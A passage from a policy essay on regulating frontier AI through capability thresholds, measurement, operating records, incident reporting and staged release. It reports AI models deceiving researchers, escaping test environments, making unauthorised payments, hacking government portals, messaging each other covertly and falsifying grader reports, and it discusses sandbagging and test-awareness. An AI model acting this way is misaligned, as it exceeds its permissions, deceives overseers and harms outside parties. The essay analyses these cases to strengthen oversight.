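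The EU gives regulators more say. Its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies that sign can use it to show that they meet the AI Act's duties, while others must show this another way. Signatories define their own risk levels in terms of model capabilities, justify them and allow a safety margin. The European Commission can question these levels, and it can fine a provider that breaches the Act up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

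OpenAI (2026) has published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit both sets of rules. The new framework applies relevant parts of the older Preparedness Framework, which also includes internal practices that go beyond current law. Regulators may find it harder to enforce a promise that appears only in the Preparedness Framework.

### A model that failed on conduct

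In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, and confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). According to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarised in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026), the model had failed to follow instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and taken actions beyond its assigned tasks.

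This is the clearest recent case of a test stopping a release, but it did not involve a capability threshold, because OpenAI objected to how the model behaved rather than to what it could do. A capability test checks whether a model could break into a system if told to, while an alignment test checks whether it would do something nobody had authorised. Two models with the same abilities can get opposite results on an alignment test, and OpenAI had released the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, only weeks before.

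Under a law based only on capability, regulators would have had no reason to treat GPT-6.1 Astra differently from its predecessor. By contrast, officials who issue permits for self-driving cars look mainly at how the car behaves and hardly at what it could do in the wrong hands.

### Why ability is hard to measure

A threshold needs a measurement precise enough to show which side of it a model is on. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has one of the most widely used measures, the time horizon. It records how long skilled people take to complete each of a set of tasks, has a model attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve to the model's chance of success:

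p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's time horizon and β sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half, so the horizon is the length of task that the model completes half the time. If β were 1, a model with a 12-hour horizon would complete a quarter of the tasks that take people 36 hours.

The best public models now reach up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, and horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly…*. Measurement is also getting harder, partly because when a model solves almost every task in a test, testers can't tell how much more it could do. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Cotra, who works at METR, wrote that its previous set of tasks was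 nearly saturated. Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

The human times are uncertain too. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data and found that an error in the human times as large as the usual difference between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At the current pace, an error by a factor k is equivalent to 3.6 × log₂(k) months of progress:

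| Source of uncertainty | Effect on the time horizon | Equivalent progress |
|---|---|---|
| Counting people's failed attempts at the tasks | 28% to 47% longer | 1 to 2 months |
| A systematic error in the human times | 2.3 times longer or shorter | About 4 months either way |
| The confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 | 5.3 to 66 hours | About 13 months from end to end |

In the same reanalysis, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. METR's trend is therefore more reliable than its figure for any single model, but a threshold depends on a single model's figure.

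Equal steps on the scale may not be equal steps in difficulty either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 models and found that going from a 3-minute horizon to 30 minutes was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a higher score is good evidence that one model is better than another, but not of how much better. A regulator therefore cannot conclude that half the work remains when a model is halfway to a threshold.

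Even the 50% success rate is an arbitrary choice. For a dangerous ability, a much lower rate may be enough. An attacker whose model succeeds in one attempt in ten has an 88% chance of at least one success in 20 independent attempts.

METR's new tasks include work that is hard to score automatically, such as designing an AI evaluation. METR staff judged none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Results like this matter for thresholds on AI self-improvement, since a model may write excellent code and still choose poor research questions. But such results depend on human judges, who are slower than an automatic check and may disagree.

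Harder tests are also expensive. Timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist work. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* puts the cost at more than a million dollars, not including the cost of writing the tasks. At the current doubling time, models could go from a 32-hour horizon to a 64-hour one in under four months.

### A simpler yardstick

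In November 2026 OpenAI proposed a measure that avoids tasks altogether. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that developers should compare models by perplexity and use it to set shared safety standards. Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the main training run, in which it learns to guess the next word fragment. If the model gives probability pᵢ to the fragment that actually comes next, then over N fragments

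loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln(pᵢ)

and perplexity is e^loss. Lower is better. OpenAI's loss was about 0.99 at GPT-3.5 and had fallen to about 0.76 when its models began to solve open mathematical problems, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). With natural logarithms, the usual choice, this means that the typical probability given to the right fragment rose from about 37% to 47%.

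On 30 November two of OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) describes two principles: the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable, and a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what models do. Altman and Brockman backed perplexity as the measure, but they did not propose a figure for the first limit, name anyone to check compliance or set a penalty for breaking the agreement.

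Unlike a FLOP count, perplexity does not make an efficiently trained model look weaker than it is. Its main drawback is that it ignores everything that happens after pretraining. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little in perplexity, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. Nearly all the company's progress in that period came from post-training and from models that reason before they answer.

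Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December. He published the company's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures. But he argued that loss misses much of what makes a model capable, is easy to game and would push developers towards more reinforcement learning if it were used to set the limit. As with the Claude Sonnet models, two OpenAI models with almost the same loss, about 0.904, scored differently on Anthropic's capability index, with GPT-4o at 127 and o1 at 142.5.

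Kaplan warned that more reinforcement learning "may be a more dangerous path". According to OpenAI's account of its August measures, part of the danger is that a model that learns from rewards can find ways to earn them without doing what its developers intended. A limit on perplexity alone could therefore slow the safer stage of training and speed up reinforcement learning.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimated how much progress would continue under a cap. Among reasoning models with publicly available weights, those with the same perplexity still improved 52% as fast as the best models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). A cap might therefore halve the pace of progress at most. Ivanov doubted that the result would apply to the leading companies, because they would put more effort into later training if a cap blocked everything else.

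The companies' figures are not comparable either, because each tests its models on its own private code. A developer that wanted to stay under a capability threshold could test on code that is harder to predict, and so report a higher loss for the same model. Outside evaluators could fix this by testing every company's models on the same secret text, though they would also have to correct for differences in how models divide text into tokens. Perplexity would then be a reasonable signal that a model needs closer testing, but it could not show whether the model can help with a weapon.

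### How to stay under a capability threshold

Testers can easily miss an ability if they don't look hard for it. Elicitation, or bringing out everything a model can do, takes good instructions, suitable tools and many attempts. If an attack works one time in ten, a tester who gives the model a single attempt will usually record a failure. Such under-testing need not be dishonest, since elicitation is slow and expensive. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found accountability rules in 12 companies' policies but commitments on elicitation in only seven.

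A developer can also choose tests that suit it, especially if the threshold is vague. OpenAI's High level for cybersecurity depends largely on whether a model automates attacks. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review of the 2025 version, objects that a model could help human hackers enormously before it automated anything. One part of the Critical definition also requires a model to work without human intervention. A model that needed a hint every few hours might not meet that requirement, but it could be almost as dangerous if attackers supplied the hints. A developer that ran only fully autonomous tests would be following its definition but would miss this danger.

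A developer could also train a model to refuse the kinds of questions asked in a weapons test, or to answer them badly, while leaving most of the underlying knowledge in place. Ordinary safety training can have the same effect by accident. Testers therefore need a version of the model that does not refuse. Otherwise, they may conclude that a model lacks dangerous abilities when it has only been trained to refuse.

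A company can also rewrite the threshold as its models approach it. According to GovAI, Anthropic promised in its original 2023 policy to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. On 24 February 2026 it published a much-changed third version, which separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it recommended for the whole industry. AI Productivity's *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap* reports that the company had found its thresholds "far more ambiguous" than expected. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0*, an online summary, describes a softer commitment in place of the pause, under which Anthropic will publish its case for continuing and proceed if the safeguards are adequate. Critics cited in the summary argue that a company adopts a pause clause to bind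 itself, so the policy loses its credibility when the clause is removed.

Anthropic's argument has some merit, because if one careful company stops and its rivals do not, less careful developers may give the public the same dangerous ability. OpenAI has a similar provision. AiNews reports that the company may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, and OpenAI has promised to announce any adjustment publicly. But if every company may relax its rules when a rival does, the least careful one can lower the standard for all of them.

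Companies can also drop a whole category. OpenAI's first framework had thresholds for persuasion, with a Critical level for models that could talk almost anyone into acting on a belief against their own interests. OpenAI removed the category in 2025, saying it did not fit its definition of severe harm. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, also by Mowshowitz, found that reason unconvincing. Outsiders can't always tell a good-faith revision from a convenient one, so the timing matters. Eleven days after it was unable to rule out Critical ability in Astra, OpenAI announced that it would change its framework. Its stated aim was to broaden the safeguards, which points to good faith, but a company could use the same moment to weaken them.

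The last problem is that some models can recognise a test and behave differently during it, so a low score may not reflect how they would behave in ordinary use. Rewording a threshold cannot solve this, because the threshold relies on the test result. OpenAI's framework includes deliberate underperformance only among its research categories, the areas where the company does not yet have good enough threat models or tests, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*.

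### Outside testers, margins and published changes

Outside testers can catch weak elicitation and tests chosen to suit the company, if the company gives them enough access. When METR evaluated GPT-5 before its release in 2025, it asked OpenAI to complete a checklist of things that could have made the results misleading. *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) records that the answers raised METR's confidence in the measurements. An AI review of the model's reasoning also suggested that deliberate underperformance was unlikely, though it found many cases of cheating.

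Giving an outside evaluator access does not guarantee that the public learns much. In autumn 2026 METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic had a legitimate reason, which was to keep information from competitors. The agreement let METR reveal that evidence had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that evidence, so readers at least knew what kind of evidence was missing.

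Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes to embed evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to that of the company's internal risk teams, to verify safety practices and report incidents. This would be a much stronger check than a test shortly before release, though the company could presumably withdraw the invitation. Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety* makes a looser commitment to involve outside parties "where required or appropriate". There may also be too few good testers. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that limited capacity can delay METR's measurements or make it skip some releases.

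Margins help with honest error and infrequent testing. Google DeepMind (2025) applies some safeguards before a model reaches one of its critical capability levels, and in April 2026 it added a second set of "tracked" levels in certain areas. The right margin depends on how fast models improve and how imprecise the test is. Suppose a regulator set a threshold at a 40-hour time horizon and required a test every six months. At the current pace, the horizon would grow about 3.2-fold between tests. If the measurement could also be off by a factor of 2.3, a developer could be sure of staying below the threshold until the next test only if its latest result were under about 5.5 hours. With monthly tests, that limit would be about 14 hours.

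The best public models already reach up to 27 hours, so either margin would bring them under the safeguards. A developer that considers this excessive can narrow the margin by testing more often or more accurately. Better tests would then save it money, which reverses its usual incentive.

Requiring or choosing to publish changes makes it harder for developers to rewrite a threshold quietly. Under SB 53, a large developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version within 30 days and justify the change. Anthropic's policy includes a changelog, and Google DeepMind lists its past versions, although *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* notes that the April 2026 update was its first without a press release. The same review concluded that the framework still relied on internal judgement, with limited outside accountability.

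Publication lets critics object, but a company can still loosen a threshold just before a model would have crossed it. A stricter rule would hold each model to the framework in force when its training began, unless the newer version was stricter.

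## Would an operating record work for frontier AI?

No frontier AI law in force lets a developer earn wider permission with a clean record, as makers of robotaxis, engines and drugs can. Such a law would make sense only if the record were good evidence of safety. That depends on six conditions, which the older fields meet reasonably well:

| Condition | An example from an older field |
|---|---|
| Failures, or their warning signs, are common enough to count | Twin-engine airliners have about one engine shutdown every 6,200 flights |
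| The product stays the same while the record grows | A drug's molecule does not change between the first trial and the pharmacy |
| The trial resembles later use | California wants test miles from throughout the operational design domain |
| People notice failures and trace them to the product | Engine makers must report every unplanned shutdown |
| Early failures are bearable and reversible | After a shutdown, the other engine can carry the aircraft to an airport |
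| No adversary is waiting for wider access | Metal wears out at the same rate whatever routes the FAA has approved |

Frontier models meet these conditions for some harms and fail them badly for others.

### Ordinary users and rare attackers

A popular model handles so many conversations that its developer can measure common faults within days. Help with a biological weapon is different, because the harm requires a person who wants to kill many people and has the skill to use the help. Suppose one user in 100 million is such a person, one in 10,000 is a scammer, and the model helps anyone who asks. The developer first tries it on a million people:

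| Type of user | Expected number in a trial of 1 million | Expected number among 1 billion users |
|---|---|---|
| Scammers | 100 | 100,000 |
| Capable mass attackers | 0.01 | 10 |

These shares are invented, but any plausible figures would leave a wide gap between the rows. The trial would quickly show that the model helps scammers. But there would be a 99% chance that the trial included no mass attacker, even though the model would help any who used it. An assessor who initially thought the model equally likely to be safe or unsafe should put the chance that it is safe at only 50.3% after a trial in which it helped no mass attacker.

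Billions of ordinary conversations have the same weakness. A request for a recipe does not show how the model would answer a poisoner. The rule of three wrongly assumes that every conversation has the same chance of disaster. Even if that were true, a billion clean conversations would only rule out rates above about three disasters per billion, so there could still be about 300 in the next 100 billion.

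An attacker can also wait until access widens. While a model has few users and staff are watching closely, an attack is likely to fail and to delay the wider release. An attacker can likewise spend months asking harmless questions to earn a more trusted account.

Developers can count the attempts that their safeguards block as warning signs. Suppose testers plant attacks and find that the safeguards stop 95% of them. If the safeguards then stop 190 real attempts, about ten others probably got through. Such estimates are probably the best statistical evidence available about misuse, but they assume that planted attacks resemble real ones. That assumption is least likely to hold for the most skilled attackers, because they can spread their questions over several accounts or models.

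### A product that changes every few weeks

Frontier models do not stay the same for long. Gemini 4 Neon, released on 18 November 2026, was Google DeepMind's fourth model in seven weeks. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September and GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

Seven weeks is long enough to count common errors, but not to find harms that stay hidden for months. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that on 26 June, a model from the GPT-5.6 Sol family found a cryptocurrency wallet during a test and made a payment from it without permission. OpenAI discovered the payment in September, the month it launched the model's successor.

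A developer could instead pool the records of successive versions, as Waymo does with its miles. That works if each version fails in the same ways as the last, only less often. But new abilities can bring new kinds of failure. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains that its earlier models usually stopped when they reached the limits of their test environment. A newer model, built to work alone for very long periods, often kept trying, and in one case it spent an hour finding a way out. The earlier models' record could not have shown how the new one would behave, just as decades of safe flying by older 737s gave no evidence about MCAS.

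### Failures before release

A law that started the operating record at release would have missed many of this year's safety incidents. The six cases that OpenAI published in September arose in training and evaluation and involved unreleased models, according to Kanchwala's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework*.

Companies also use unreleased models for their own work. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) explains how this internal deployment differs from a public service. Staff may use versions that comply with any request. A model may be able to read the company's private code, change experimental code and start training runs, while customers get a version with more safeguards and fewer permissions. An internal record therefore shows how a model behaves with broad access and trusted users, but little about what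 anonymous customers would do with it.

The product is also harder to define inside a company. Kwon and Casper point out that staff can keep training a model on company data, connect it to other systems and copy it for different purposes, without any release that marks a new version. Small changes can add up to a large one before anybody reassesses the model.

Current laws cover internal use only in part. California and New York require a public transparency report when a developer deploys a model, which both define as making it available to a third party. Both also require large developers to assess the risks of internal use, review them before using a model "extensively" inside the company, and send the state a summary every quarter. Neither law defines "extensively", and Kwon and Casper note that officials receive summaries without the underlying test data. The EU's AI Act probably covers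 most internal use, because it applies to systems that a provider puts into service for its own use. But a provider must give regulators a detailed report on a model only when it places the model on the market.

A federal bill introduced in 2025 has a larger gap. It would ban developers from deploying a model without complying, but it defines deployment as release outside the developer's custody, so a company could use a model internally for years without breaking the ban. Officials could demand the model's code and weights, but they would first need to know which company to ask. New York requires large developers to register, so officials there know which companies to watch, but not which models those companies are running.

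Internal use could still serve as a supervised trial, like testing a self-driving car with a driver at the wheel. Supervision would have to begin when staff first give a model real work, and someone would have to be able to stop the model.

### Incidents that took months to find

By 16 October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases of its models misbehaving. They dated from January to 6 October, but most happened in May or June, and Forlini reports that OpenAI did not discover or disclose them until months later. In one case, which the company rated critical, an internal model got past access controls on a government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data.

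The best-documented delay concerns Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. An OpenAI agent hacked its statistics portal and opened both public and non-public files, according to Coker (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026) gives the sequence:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 June | The agent enters the portal |
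| Mid-August | OpenAI finds the breach while reviewing old training and evaluation activity |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency responsible |
| 11 September | Agency staff read the email |
| 15 September | The agency tells the Australian Signals Directorate, which handles cyber security |
| 22 September | The agency first asks OpenAI for details |

OpenAI said it had waited to finish investigating so that it could give agencies the full details, and conceded that it should have passed on its early findings. *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (Kobie, 2026) reports the prime minister's complaint about the slow disclosure. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) uses emails and texts to show that officials in Canberra were also slow. OpenAI told the agency 84 days after the breach, having taken about eight weeks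 to notice it and nearly four more to send the email. A legal deadline for reporting would have shortened only those last four weeks.

OpenAI noticed the hack of Hugging Face sooner, but still a week late, Fortune (2026) reported in August. Outsiders found other activity first. In September, Fortune (2026) reported that independent researchers had traced OpenAI's agents to a chemistry wiki built by a high-school teacher, where the agents had made close to 30 edits, and to text-sharing sites, where they had exchanged more than 100 messages. The researchers could do this because the agents had left traces on public pages. Agents that leave none are much harder for outsiders to find.

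We cannot calculate a failure rate from the nineteen incidents because OpenAI has not said how many hours its agents worked. The count also depends on how hard the company looked. It widened its review after the Hugging Face hack, so the cluster in May and June may partly reflect where it searched. If a law granted permission based on a low count, a company that searched its logs thoroughly would look worse than one that did not.

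Companies also don't agree on what to report. Before OpenAI had its own framework, a spokesperson told IT Pro that the field had no clear standard for reporting this kind of misbehaviour (*OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*). The EU's code of practice sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, but The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that neither category clearly fits a German wiki that agents had filled with their own material.

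OpenAI then published its promised framework, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, on 16 September. It commits the company to tracking, investigating and disclosing such cases, but it is voluntary, and a company that publishes nothing has a clean public record. Of the 24 public incidents in METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, 21 came from Anthropic's own reports on its models and three from an OpenAI blog post. These counts depend more on which companies publish than on which models are safest.

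### What a developer cannot take back

A developer that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it from every customer at once, but it cannot always undo what the model has done. The long-running OpenAI model escaped its test environment to publish a better way of training a small language model in a public contest, although its instructions were to share the result only inside the company. OpenAI quickly closed the entry, but other contestants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cited it. Nobody was hurt. If a model published a working attack on a hospital's software, others could copy it just as quickly.

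Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download the model and run it on their own machines, so the developer can no longer withdraw it. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, note that the developer also loses the ability to monitor how those copies are used, update their safeguards, investigate abuse and cut off a user. They cite an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of one of Meta's Llama 2 models for under $200 of computing. A clean record for the original model is therefore weak evidence that the altered versions other people make from it will be safe.

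An operating record may have little time to build up before a model's weights are published. The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026 and published its weights on 4 November, so the model had at most 12 days of public use before a step that Moonshot could not reverse. As a precaution, the company had also removed material on cyberattacks from the training data, which cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, The Next Web reported in October. The previous version had scored 33%.

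Open weights also let people keep their data private, adapt a model to a neglected language, study how it works and avoid depending on a few companies. Toh and Jain want to preserve these benefits for less capable models and restrict only frontier models. They note that a US government agency concluded in 2024 that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights. Models have improved a great deal since then, which weakens that conclusion, but the benefits of open weights have grown too.

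### The case for gradual release

Developers have a good argument for learning from use because tests miss things. OpenAI gave its long-running model to a limited group of staff and watched what it did. The model misbehaved in ways the company's tests had not covered, so OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new tests. It found that the model had become worse at remembering its instructions in long sessions, and trained it to remember them better. It also added a monitor that follows a whole session, because steps that are each acceptable can together lead to an unacceptable result.

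OpenAI then replayed a small set of the sessions in which the model had misbehaved, this time with the new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and the company judged everything they missed to be of low severity. It restored limited access only after this test. OpenAI says that "No fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior," so more laboratory testing might never have revealed these faults.

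In some ways AI suits gradual release better than cars or drugs do. A developer can log every session, run the same task again on a new version, and withdraw the old version within minutes, whereas a drug company cannot recall pills that patients have already swallowed. Bommasani and colleagues recommend a system for reporting harmful events after release, because even perfectly designed policies could not prevent every bad outcome. Delaying release also has a drawback, since people who defend computer networks need strong models too.

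However, finding faults in use does not show that few remain. On 20 July OpenAI wrote that it had seen no serious circumvention of its safeguards in the several weeks since it restored access. It did not yet know that other agents had entered Australian government systems a month earlier, during training and evaluation. The statement about the restored model may well have been true, but a few weeks without observing a failure are weak evidence when a company can take two months to notice one.

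Automated review may not close this gap soon. In the hospital data case, the AI grader marked some of the offending answers wrong and others right. In the 6 October incident, another automated grader tried to upload fraudulent reports of its findings.

### Stages that already exist

Developers already release some models in stages. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026 and explained that they are the same underlying model. Anybody can use Fable, which has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. They qualify by who they are and what they do, rather than by how many months they have used Fable without misusing it. This is the right thing to check because an attacker can fake a record of safe use, although a genuine laboratory can still employ a dangerous person.

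Google instead opened Gemini 4 Carbon to selected users in October. Such a group can find errors that testers missed, but it is less likely than the general public to include an attacker, so a trial without incidents is weak evidence about misuse. No law sets a minimum number of users or weeks before Google may open the model to everyone. OpenAI did use evidence to move its long-running model between stages, but it chose the evidence and made the decision itself.

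Toh and Jain propose a scheme that would give an operating record a limited role. Regulators would sort models into three tiers, for learning, exploration and frontier use, according to capability, autonomy, the stakes of the field and intended purpose. A model's highest rating on any of these would decide its tier. A model with a good incident history, strong test results and robust safeguards would get the widest access its tier allows. A model without them would get the narrowest access or move provisionally to the next stricter tier. A clean record could not move a highly capable model into a more open tier.

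That limit is sensible because an operating record is a better reason to narrow access than to widen it. One serious incident can show that a model is unsafe at its current stage, but months without one may show only that nobody able and willing to cause harm with it has tried yet.

### An FDA for AI?

In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who wrote a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell conclude that simply copying the FDA's drug-approval system would work badly for frontier AI. They give four reasons, which events in 2026 help to illustrate.

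A frontier AI product is hard to define. An approved drug is a particular molecule at a particular dose, while Fable and Mythos are one model with different safeguards. Customers can also add tools that change what either can do.

Nobody can list the possible harms of frontier AI or put probabilities on them. A drug company must name in advance the outcome that will decide its trial, but it would have been hard to name edits to a teacher's chemistry wiki in advance as a harm of AI.

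The risks of deploying frontier AI may spread to other systems and to people outside the deployment. A drug trial compares separate patients, and one patient's pill usually does not affect another's health. OpenAI's agents left links and messages to help each other with their tasks, and they entered the systems of organisations that had never agreed to take part in an experiment.

Finally, one company trains a model and others modify it or build products on it, so a licence held by the first may not control what the others do.

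Carpenter and Ezell do not rule out approval. They expect regulators to learn from other kinds of AI rules and think better tests could overcome some of these problems.

*Certified Safe*, from the same year, is more optimistic and bases its scheme on how the FAA certifies aircraft. A developer would need permission before starting a large training run. During training, the regulator would list requirements and the developer would plan an experiment for each. If the finished model passed, the regulator would issue a document setting out how the model could legally be deployed and what the developer had to do afterwards to keep it safe. This partly solves the problem of definition, because the approval covers a model under stated conditions.

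The scheme's weak points are close to those Carpenter and Ezell identified. *Certified Safe* concedes that regulators would struggle to write a complete list of requirements and to design reliable experiments, and that a company might use a model internally without approval. It also argues that regulators would have few models to review, because dangerous abilities require enormous investment. Kaplan's disclosure that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10^26 operations makes that argument harder to rely on.

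Carpenter and Ezell make the stronger argument, against copying the FDA, because a trial can measure only the harms that somebody thought to look for. But *Certified Safe* rightly proposes oversight from early in development. If a regulator had waited for OpenAI to apply to sell its models, most of the incidents the company has published would already have happened.

### Where a record does work

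Ordinary errors meet most of the six conditions. Factual mistakes, broken code and misread instructions are common, and users can usually correct them. Nobody is deliberately holding them back until a wider release. Suppose a model makes a certain mistake in one conversation in 1,000, and an update doubles the rate. A sample of 100,000 conversations would contain about 200 cases instead of 100, an increase far too large to be chance. A busy service could collect that sample in a day.

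Developers can also find errors that nobody reports. OpenAI uses AI models to search past ChatGPT conversations, where users' settings allow it, for signs that the user's mood got worse. It found that its models were roughly twice as likely to break the company's rules for model behavior in these conversations as in others. Reviewers can use a worsening mood to choose which conversations to check, though it does not prove that the model did anything wrong.

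A record also works for routine misuse, such as spam and common scams. Many people do it and have little reason to wait, so even a small trial will include plenty of them. But scammers change their methods, so a rate measured in March may be wrong by June. The developer would have to keep measuring it, as engine makers do with their 12-month shutdown rate.

The closest match to test miles is the record of an AI agent that does one fixed job. Suppose a company uses an agent to pay invoices of up to $500, and staff check every payment. After 3,000 invoices without a serious mistake, the company can be 95% confident that the rate of serious mistakes is below about one in 1,000, as long as the invoices stay similar. It could then reasonably stop checking every payment. Before switching to a new model, the company could test that model on the same 3,000 invoices without paying anybody, which would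 be much faster than driving another 50,000 miles.

Even then, a fraudster might notice that the checks had stopped and send an invoice containing hidden instructions for the agent. The company should therefore keep the $500 limit, no matter how long the clean record gets.

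## Could one law use both kinds of threshold?

A single law can use several thresholds if each has a different job. In most published designs for frontier AI, an easily applied measure identifies the models or companies that need attention, tests show what a model can do, and the results decide the safeguards. Few of these designs use operating records, although aviation and medicine offer ways to add them.

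### A cheap filter, then tests

Heim and Koessler's proposed compute filter is the simplest of these designs. It follows their general principle that the more loosely a measure tracks risk, the lighter the duties attached to it should be. America's Environmental Protection Agency similarly checks whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration before it fully assesses the ecological risk.

A compute filter also weakens developers' incentive to avoid looking for dangerous abilities. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, warn that if a dangerous ability brought a developer under the law, developers would have a reason not to look for one. With a compute filter, a developer above the threshold has to look for dangerous abilities whatever it expects to find, though it may not look very hard.

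Ball and Ramakrishnan would rather filter by company. Their paper, published by the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, includes sample legal text that covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year or plans to in the current one. They compare AI developers with banks. Drug rules apply to the product because a drug rarely becomes riskier through anything its maker does after shipping it, but many banking rules apply to the bank because a failure inside it can make a safe product risky overnight. An AI developer could likewise cause harm by letting a rival government steal a powerful algorithm, whatever the properties of its current models.

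A spending filter would cover a large developer even if all its models stayed below 10^26 operations. The developer could try to divide its spending among several companies, but American law already has ways to treat companies under common control as one. It would be a more serious problem if small companies could build dangerous models cheaply, and Ball and Ramakrishnan concede they have no very good answer to that. They also consider mixed triggers, such as one that would regulate all the risky activities of any company that has trained a model above 10^26 operations.

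A third possible filter compares models with each other. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose that independent experts with access to confidential information check developers' safety claims. They define frontier AI as general-purpose models and systems whose performance on broad tests is no more than a year behind the best. This definition moves with the field, so legislators would not have to update a numerical threshold.

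Brundage and colleagues' definition covers models up to a year behind the best, so its range depends on the pace of progress. METR's time horizons now double about every 3.6 months, so a model a year behind has about a tenth of the best model's horizon and still qualifies. If horizons doubled only once a year, a model would need at least half the best horizon to qualify. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and add that their definition misses specialised systems that are dangerous in one field but score poorly on general tests. A compute or spending limit is also more predictable, because a developer can apply it without knowing how its rivals' models perform.

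### How much risk is too much

Unlike filters and tests, a risk threshold settles how much danger is acceptable, by limiting the probability of a stated harm. For example, a rule might cap, in percentage points, how much an AI system may raise the chance of cybercriminals causing a certain amount of damage. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) point out in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that older industries already have such limits. In the British nuclear industry, the yearly risk of death that a plant poses to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

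Risk thresholds put different dangers on the same scale. Without them, a company might unknowingly tolerate far more risk from cyberattacks than from biological weapons. The thresholds also commit the company to a limit before it sees its results.

Koessler and colleagues would use risk thresholds mainly to set capability thresholds. The regulator or company first chooses a tolerable risk, then maps the ways an ability could lead to harm, and then works out how much ability would push the risk over the limit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a regulator will accept a 1% chance per year of a successful attack, and that 50 groups will each try once a year. Each group's chance of success with the model's help must then be no more than about 1 in 5,000. If there are really 500 groups, the limit is 1 in 50,000.

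Nobody knows the number of groups that well, which is one reason why Koessler and colleagues would not yet let risk thresholds alone decide anything. There are few past incidents to learn from, and the relevant knowledge is split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which know more about who might misuse them. Companies would also have an incentive to produce low estimates. One remedy is to have a different assessor estimate the probability of each stage of an attack, from the idea for a weapon to its release. No single assessor would then determine the result, but errors in the same direction would multiply. If five assessors each halved their estimate, the combined probability would fall by a factor of 32.

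Koessler and colleagues therefore want risk estimates to inform decisions alongside other evidence. If an estimate exceeds the limit, a company might have to notify its board or a regulator, or run more tests. They recommend collecting data on near misses and small-scale harm to improve the estimates, and a good operating record could supply some of that data.

### What the experts agreed on

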